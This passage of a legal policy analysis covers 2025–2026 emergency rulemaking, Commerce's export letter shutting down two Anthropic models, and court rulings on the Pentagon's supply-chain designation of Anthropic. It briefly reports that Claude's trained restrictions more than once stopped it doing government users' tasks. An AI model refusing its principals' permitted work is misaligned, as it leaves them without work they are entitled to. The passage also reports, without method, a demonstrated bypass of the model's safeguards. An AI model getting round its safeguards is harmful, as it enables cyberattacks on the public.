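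Five environmental groups sued and asked the D.C. Circuit to throw out the rule at once or at least suspend it. The court refused on October 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *Green Groups Lose Bid to Halt Deadline Extension for Steel Rule* (2025). E&E News' *Court spurns enviro bid to toss steel industry break* reported that the judges thought the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action". The groups then filed their main brief. On December 3, before the court heard argument, EPA answered the comments and issued a final rule with the same deadlines.

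In *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided in July 2026, Judge Rao wrote that the dispute over good cause was moot. Even if EPA had been wrong to skip comments in July 2025, it had since taken comments, and canceling the interim rule would not change any mill's deadline. The court cited *Little Sisters* for the point that comments on an interim rule count.

The groups had also lost on substance, because Rao held that problems EPA had found justified more time. For example, EPA had found that it based one pollution limit on occasions when operators had at least two hours to prepare, then applied it to occasions when they had little or no warning.

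That part of the opinion also shows how an agency can avoid a time limit. The Clean Air Act lets EPA suspend a rule for up to three months while reconsidering it. In 2018 the same court struck down a 20-month delay because EPA's only reason was that it wanted more time to reconsider. This time EPA relied on its separate power to set practicable deadlines and made specific findings about each standard. An agency could avoid a statute's short time limit on AI holds in the same way if it had another power to restrict the model for longer.

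Because the case was moot, the court did not decide whether EPA had good cause. The mills had five months of relief under the interim rule before EPA responded to any comments. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that a challenge to another EPA interim rule, which delayed limits on methane and other pollution from oil and gas sites, was also moot. EPA issued the final version of that rule on the same day in December as the final rule for the mills.

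A third case suggests that EPA's claims of urgency needed more scrutiny. In July 2025 EPA delayed standards for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, saying the deadlines were infeasible. Later that year it withdrew the delay, saying it did not believe the companies faced significant immediate difficulties. Trump then exempted every coke oven for two years under a separate power in the Clean Air Act, giving much the same reason EPA had just abandoned.

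### Immigration appeals and foreign affairs

The Department of Justice had less success with its interim final rule on the Board of Immigration Appeals, published on February 6, 2026. The rule would have required the board to dismiss every appeal unless a majority of its members voted within 10 days to hear it. The department relied on the exceptions for procedure and foreign affairs, not on urgency.

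In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), Judge Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia canceled the main parts of the rule on March 8, the day before it was due to take effect. According to Ligon's (2026) summary, Moss read the foreign affairs exemption to cover only rules that "clearly and directly" involve the conduct of international relations. A rule on how a board in the United States handles appeals does not qualify, even though the people appealing are foreign citizens.

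The department had little basis for calling the ordinary procedure unworkable. In August 2020 it had proposed other changes to the same appeals, taken comments for 30 days and issued a final rule by December.

Moss let some minor provisions take effect, such as one requiring both sides to file their briefs at the same time. The department might have been allowed to adopt those provisions without taking comments, and the challengers had not shown that the provisions would cause irreparable harm. The government appealed on May 8, and Hart-Curran and Kranz recorded no decision on the appeal when they updated their paper in August. If the ruling stands, an agency could not avoid taking comments on an AI rule merely by saying that foreign governments might misuse the models.

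### Airport workers and kitchen stoves

Two further cases concerned rules from the Biden administration. In 2023 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) told the largest airports to begin random physical screening of workers who enter secure areas, because it feared that an employee could help someone smuggle a weapon onto a plane. The TSA had asked only airport operators for comments, not the workers, relying on its own regulation about changes to airport security plans.

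In *City of Billings v. TSA* (2025), Chief Judge Srinivasan wrote for the D.C. Circuit that an agency cannot use its own regulation to exempt itself from the Act. The TSA did not claim good cause, which would have been awkward after it had spent almost three years on the rule. Srinivasan noted that the agency could try to show good cause in another case. The court also left open whether the TSA could use its shorter procedure to change a single airport's plan.

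The airports won, but they still had to screen their workers. The court vacated the rule but withheld the formal order that would put its decision into effect, because it accepted that ending the screening could endanger passengers. The TSA may keep the rule in force until it properly adopts a new one or decides it doesn't need one. It has to report its progress every 60 days, but the court set no final deadline. A judge who believed an AI model was dangerous might likewise leave a defective hold in force.

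The other case involved a direct final rule, which normally takes effect only if nobody objects. A 2007 law gives the Department of Energy its own version for appliance standards. The department first needs a joint recommendation from people who fairly represent the relevant points of view. It then publishes the rule, takes comments for at least 110 days, and must withdraw the rule if an objection "may provide a reasonable basis" for withdrawal.

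In February 2024 the department used this procedure to set energy standards for stoves, after an ordinary proposal had met strong opposition. It kept the rule even though a group of states objected on the last day for comments. The states said, among other things, that the rule required a more complicated power supply that would break down sooner.

In *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy* (2026), decided on August 11, Judge Oldham held for the Fifth Circuit that the department should have withdrawn the rule. No state had signed the joint recommendation, though the law names states as an example of the parties it should represent, and the objection about reliability easily met the low standard for withdrawal. Judge Haynes would only have told the department to reconsider. The decision interprets one energy statute, so it doesn't directly limit good cause. But Oldham described interim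 and direct final rules in general as ways agencies had tried to exploit the good cause exception, which suggests how some judges will approach them.

The department had also argued that the states sued too late. The law gives challengers 60 days, and the department counted from publication, which would have ended the right to sue 50 days before the comment period closed. Oldham counted from August 2024, when the department rejected the objections. This protects people who comment before they sue, but it can also make them wait to sue. The stove rule took effect in June, two months before the department answered the objections, and under the court's reasoning a lawsuit filed between those dates would have been premature.

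### How long the rules lasted

| Rule | Took effect | What stopped or replaced it | Time in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of airport workers | September 2023 | Nothing yet; the court ruled against it in August 2025 but left it in place | 23 months before the ruling |
| Stove standards | June 2024 | Fifth Circuit decision, August 2026 | 26 months |
| Steel mill deadlines | July 2025 | EPA's own final rule, December 2025 | 5 months |
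| Truck and bus licenses | September 2025 | D.C. Circuit stay, November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Immigration appeals (main parts) | Never | District court decision, March 2026 | None |

When judges decided whether an agency could skip public comment, the agency lost. They wanted evidence of a specific danger, or an exemption that clearly fit. These rulings should encourage agencies to prepare their cases carefully, but an agency that needs a rule only briefly has a reason not to, because the rule could expire before a court stops it. The court that suspended the license rule acted faster than any other court that stopped a rule already in force, yet a three-week hold on an AI release would have expired first. The immigration ruling came sooner only because the department had left a month between publishing its rule and applying it.

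A developer would probably have a better chance of quick relief than the environmental groups did. The truck drivers got a stay partly because they stood to lose their businesses, and a company barred from selling its main product could make a similar argument. The groups in the steel case were trying to restore a restriction on someone else, and had to persuade the court that a few more months of pollution justified emergency action.

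Mootness would also work differently. The steel case became moot because EPA replaced its interim rule with a properly made one, whereas a short hold would become moot when it ended. A court could still rule if the developer was likely to face another hold, as the D.C. Circuit did for Vanda over its fast-track request. A ruling might stop the agency from doing the same thing again, but it would not restore the weeks the developer had lost.

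## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026, and what followed

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after the American AI company Anthropic released them. It lifted the restriction after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it. By comparison, the D.C. Circuit took six weeks to suspend the rule on truck drivers' licenses. Commerce imposed the restriction by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the tool it had used to begin its controls on AI chips. It did not issue a rule or claim good cause.

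### A voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had told officials to design a review of new AI models that would be voluntary for developers. The concern was Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public. Only a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government could test it, through Project Glasswing.

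Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

In the same 60 days, officials had to design a framework under which developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A public release would come after that, so the whole process could last longer than 30 days. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China.

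Trump also specified that nothing in section 3 authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorizing it, and the order cited none. But another clause preserved all of agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the order created no rights that a court could enforce. Commerce could therefore still use the export statute, and Anthropic could not have won a lawsuit merely by citing the clause on licensing.

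### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours looking for ways around Fable's safeguards.

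At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to export either model, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country. The requirement covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

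Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, although Commerce had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, also lost access. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about citizenship. Collecting it might allow Anthropic to keep serving Americans under a similar letter.

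Commerce eased the restriction in two steps. In a second letter on June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick wrote that working with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

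On June 30 Lutnick announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had withdrawn the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

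### Two accounts of the bypass

The government acted after learning that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but it and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, gave the administration's. He said that a partner trusted by both the company and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly used export controls as a last resort.

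Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the letter. The company said that the letter contained no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It also said no tester had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a broad range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, no developer could release anything, because none can rule out bypasses completely.

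At the end of June Anthropic said that the bypass came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It also disclosed something it had not mentioned on June 12, that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all produced the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

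The comparison with other models is the most informative evidence that either side has made public. A bypass gives an attacker little if it unlocks only what weaker models already offer. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, and the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials could reasonably have worried that a more skilled user would get further, since only Fable's safeguards separated the public from Mythos. Anthropic also expected somebody to find a universal bypass eventually, though the administration has not published evidence that this was likely soon.

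The accounts also do not establish what happened before the letter. Anthropic's two statements do not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. If Sacks is right that the company refused such a request, Anthropic had some warning and a chance to respond, and the letter looks less abrupt.

### An interim control on an emerging technology

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Lutnick cited two legal provisions in it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, is part of the 2018 export statute and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

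Commerce could make a good argument that a model with Mythos's hacking abilities is an emerging technology and essential to national security, and courts rarely second-guess that kind of judgment. It is less clear whether the government had first identified the models as such a technology. Section 4817 sets out a process for doing so that involves several departments and allows public comment. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed Commerce to bypass it.

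The government could answer that Congress provided interim controls for cases that cannot wait, and that Congress expressly mentioned informing one person as a way to impose them. BIS had also included AI in its 2018 request for comments on emerging technologies. But BIS had only asked the public which kinds of AI to control, and the two models were three days old when the letter arrived. If Commerce can impose an interim control on a technology it has not identified, it can avoid the public process whenever it likes.

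### A risk of military-intelligence use

Lutnick also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS send "is informed" letters about an item "subject to" the regulations. To send one, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or serve their purposes.

It is uncertain whether the models were such an item. The export statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify what the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The firm says that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulation's definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer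 to AI.

Model weights fit export law better. Rozenshtein calls them the "actual technology item", and when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained 4E091, the unenforced entry for the weights of some powerful closed models. A control on weights would have barred some of Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including people who could fix the safeguards, from working with the weights. It would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive them.

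The finding of risk is easier to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding a factual basis. Foreign intelligence services would want a tool that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

The regulation covers a list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered the whole world. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* also called the letter's breadth unprecedented, because Commerce's earlier letters had mostly concerned sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. Even under the deemed export rule, a Canadian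 engineer's access in San Francisco would count as an export to Canada, which does not pose the danger that section 744.22 addresses.

The government's best reply is that goods and information do not stay where a company first sends them. A Chinese agent could open an account that appears to be in Canada, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. R Street opposed the letter, but it supports part of this argument by noting that users can easily disguise their location and that Anthropic did not ask for their nationality. Lutnick's later references to "diversion risks" fit the same theory. The theory could justify asking Anthropic to check who its foreign users were, but it is a less convincing reason to cut off all of them, including allied governments and Anthropic's own staff, whose identities the company knew.

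### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Even if the models were controlled technology, Commerce had power only over exports. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick restricted both sending a model out of the United States and releasing it to a foreign national. Serving most of Fable's foreign users involved neither, because the model stayed on Anthropic's computers and only its answers went out over the internet.

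BIS had previously treated this kind of service as outside its control. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says companies widely relied on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS wrote that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

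In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Critics of the letter infer that BIS did not already have that power. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle an unclear point of law.

The strongest argument that remote use is an export concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If a competitor can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, Commerce could argue that selling those answers amounts to releasing the technology.

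The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it to object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't create an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't create one either. Commerce could say that distillation works better than reconstructing source code, but even successful distillation produces a new model and doesn't reveal the original weights.

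Rozenshtein also suggests that particular answers might themselves be controlled technology. An answer that explains how to build a restricted cyberattack tool could qualify, and Anthropic would certainly have sent it to the user. This theory could support a ban on specific kinds of output. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including for harmless uses such as help with an email. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point the two sides disputed.

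Treating access as a release also creates a problem for Commerce, because the regulations exempt software that a company has distributed widely. Anthropic had offered Fable to the public for three days, so if every user received the model in a legal sense, it could argue that it had published the model. The more natural view is that users received only a service, in which case the model was neither published nor exported.

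No other statute offered a clearly better basis. The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that law bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A 2019 executive order on information technology mainly covered imports from foreign adversaries. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that neither the Act nor the order clearly supported the letter.

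Commerce's strongest protection was the export statute's exemption from ordinary court review. A challenger could argue only that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Rozenshtein criticized the letter but still thought there was a "facially plausible legal framework" for it. A judge might have upheld the restriction on sending weights abroad and struck down the restriction on remote use, which would have been a nearly complete victory for the public.

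### Questions from Congress

Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a letter on June 18 with twelve questions and asked for answers by June 26. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

Besides asking about the legal authority, the members asked which tests Commerce had relied on and who had run them. They asked whether other models had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested those models against the same standard. They also asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, and whether the company had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix it. Finally, they asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, how long a decision would take, and who would make it. A drug developer facing a clinical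 hold could answer most of these questions by reading the FDA's regulations.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told a House budget hearing in July that Commerce had not put the letter through an interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before it sends an "is informed" letter.

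This answers the question only for section 744.22(b). Commerce had also relied on section 4817, under which those departments help identify emerging technologies. If Commerce needed that provision to justify the letter, the lack of any interagency process is a more serious defect than Kessler suggested.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. By Anthropic's account, CAISI thought highly even of the old safeguards, though it may have reached that view only after the letter. A dated summary of CAISI's findings would help show whether the evidence came before the decision.

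### The Legion suit

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, uses Anthropic's models in software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. On June 23, Legion asked the federal district court in Washington to cancel the letter, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a small company could not recover ground lost to competitors during the shutdown.

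Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded both the export statute and the emergency powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable's answers were informational materials, which the emergency powers statute protects. The exemption still allows arguments that Commerce exceeded its powers.

The court never decided Legion's case. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, as explained in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Legion might have continued the case by arguing that Commerce was likely to impose similar controls again, and Lutnick's second letter would have helped because it warned that the restrictions could change. But a small company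 has little reason to pay for a lawsuit over software it can use again.

As a result, no court has ruled on whether remote use of an AI model is an export. HSF Kramer concludes that a developer may get its model back sooner by cooperating than by suing. That was true here, but cooperating involved commitments that went well beyond fixing one bypass. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, dedicated staff, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government, so it might have offered part of this anyway.

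### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government also slowed a release by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, this time without a formal order. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. It had shown the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, gave it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

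OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while officials worked out a "repeatable process" for later models. The framework under Trump's executive order was not due until August 1, so the government asked for a staged release before it had settled the rules for one. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

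The delay lasted 12 days, and unlike the Anthropic shutdown it did not take a product away from people who were already using it. OpenAI also kept its first customers. For the government, asking before the launch was the better method. But a request gives a developer nothing to challenge in court. OpenAI could legally have refused, but Commerce had shut down Anthropic's best models two weeks earlier.

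### The unpublished framework

The White House says it finalized the framework on August 1, but it has described the framework only in general terms. The advocacy group Protect Democracy complained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, the participating companies or its legal basis. The group had filed a public records request in August. On September 1 it sued four offices, including the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director, to enforce the request, and asked for a preliminary injunction.

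The government has a good reason to keep some of it secret. If it published its tests of hacking ability, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government was interested in. But this doesn't justify keeping developers from knowing how long a review takes or who makes the decision. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they faced a review.

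In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it, in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. Conner also asked whether a developer that joined could still share its models with other governments. The answer affects allies as well as companies, because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable before its release.

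### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner argues in the August article that the administration has created a licensing system without saying so. Conner concedes that no single step did this, but the government now decides what standard a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The export letter made the arrangement hard to refuse, because every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of Conner's, reached the same conclusion on June 26 in *What Should Be Done* (2026). R Street called the letter the preclearance that Trump had disclaimed, with less process than the voluntary version.

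The counterargument is that developers remain legally free to stay out of the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the review will miss dangerous models if major companies decline to take part. It also notes that Trump's order neither defines a covered frontier model nor provides new money for the work.

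Kessler's testimony supports Conner. A member of Congress asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer did not follow the executive order's path. The threat of such restrictions makes the voluntary program much less voluntary. That threat depends on the legal theory behind the June letter, but a developer might lose weeks of sales before it could prove the theory wrong.

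The arrangement still falls short of licensing, in which an applicant can normally read the criteria, submit an application and appeal a refusal. Conner accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But Conner objects to letting officials decide in secret, especially when the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether Commerce singled out Anthropic because of its model or because of the supply-chain dispute.

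### The safeguards in the letter

Commerce Secretary Lutnick put the order in writing, named both models, cited legal authority and narrowed the restriction after two weeks. An FDA clinical hold can be just as fast, but it gives the company considerably more procedural protection.

| Safeguard | Commerce's letter of June 12 | FDA clinical hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Two legal provisions, but no details of the danger | A brief explanation immediately, and written reasons within 30 days |
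| Evidence | None in the letter; officials described some to Anthropic verbally | Usually the sponsor's own data, which FDA already has |
| End date | None | None |
| Route to lift it | A license application or negotiation, with no published criteria or deadline | A written response to each problem, which FDA must answer within 30 days |
| Review inside the government | No interagency review and no set appeal | Appeal to more senior FDA officials, without a fixed deadline |
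| Review in court | Only for a plain excess of power or a constitutional violation | Ordinary review of whether FDA acted reasonably |

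## Court rulings on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026

Anthropic did not challenge the June export letter in court, but it was already suing the government over an earlier action. In March 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, excluding it from defense work. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September.

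The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept one. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could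 conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3.

### What the two laws require

Sections 3252 and 4713 both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain information technology contracts. Both require the Secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The table draws on the California order for section 3252 and on the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) for section 4713.

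| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defense authorization act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, extracting data from, or otherwise manipulating an information technology product |
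| Notice to the supplier | None required | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision |
| Urgent cases | No separate rule | The agency may delay notice if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable afterwards |
| Court | An ordinary suit in a district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

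Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, thought Congress had left a requirement to notify the supplier out of section 3252 because it was worried about foreign adversaries, who mostly lack due process rights. The Secretary must instead consult other officials and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Section 4713 is closer to the emergency powers in other fields, but unlike good cause, urgency under it only postpones the supplier's chance to respond.

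### The California judgment

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, then ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, without a trial, because the facts that mattered were undisputed.

The due process claim first required Anthropic to show that the government had taken something the Constitution protects. Damage to reputation is not enough by itself, but Anthropic had also lost the right to compete for government work, and Lin held that the two losses together entitled it to a hearing. The government could postpone that hearing only by showing real urgency. Lin gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, which the group could move if warned.

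The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model that the Pentagon has deployed. The government offered nothing to contradict this, but argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it, so Lin saw no reason why the Pentagon could not hear from Anthropic before making the designation. A prior hearing would also have been useful because Anthropic, which saw the memo only after it sued, could easily have corrected Michael's mistake.

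Lin relied partly on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had labeled the company Hesai a "Chinese military company". As Lin read the decision, the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and let a company reply in writing before attaching such a label, unless it shows a particular need for speed, which requires more than a general appeal to national security.

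Anthropic also won on its retaliation claim. It had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without those statements. Lin found direct evidence in what the officials wrote. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

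The government argued that it had acted because of the contract dispute and would have done so even if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted restrictions of this kind for two years, while giving the company high security clearances and praising Claude. No one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Days before Hegseth called the company a threat, he had proposed declaring it essential to national security, and on March 4 Michael emailed that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

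On the Administrative Procedure Act claims, the government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin found that the designation was also unlawful. Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measures were available but had not discussed any, even in his notices to Congress. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

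Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael had written the memo one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, and the government's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally consider only the agency's record, but they may look further if a challenger shows bad faith. Lin used that exception to admit Michael's email, though the other evidence was sufficient.

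Eight other agencies had cut off Anthropic on Trump's instructions. Section 558 of the Act requires agency orders to be "authorized by law", and Lin held that these orders were not. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers.

Lin ruled that Anthropic should get both vacatur and a permanent injunction, and refused to delay the injunction by even seven days. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit had left the company's designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. Lin thought that remedy inadequate for Anthropic because the Pentagon's errors went beyond procedure. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement decisions.

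In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit case. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin allowed, but it does not explain why a defense contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work.

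### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic had less success from the start in the D.C. Circuit, which refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court agreed, however, to hear the case quickly.

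The judges disagreed at the argument in May. Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The court accepted that the restrictions and the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether the model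 would work when needed.

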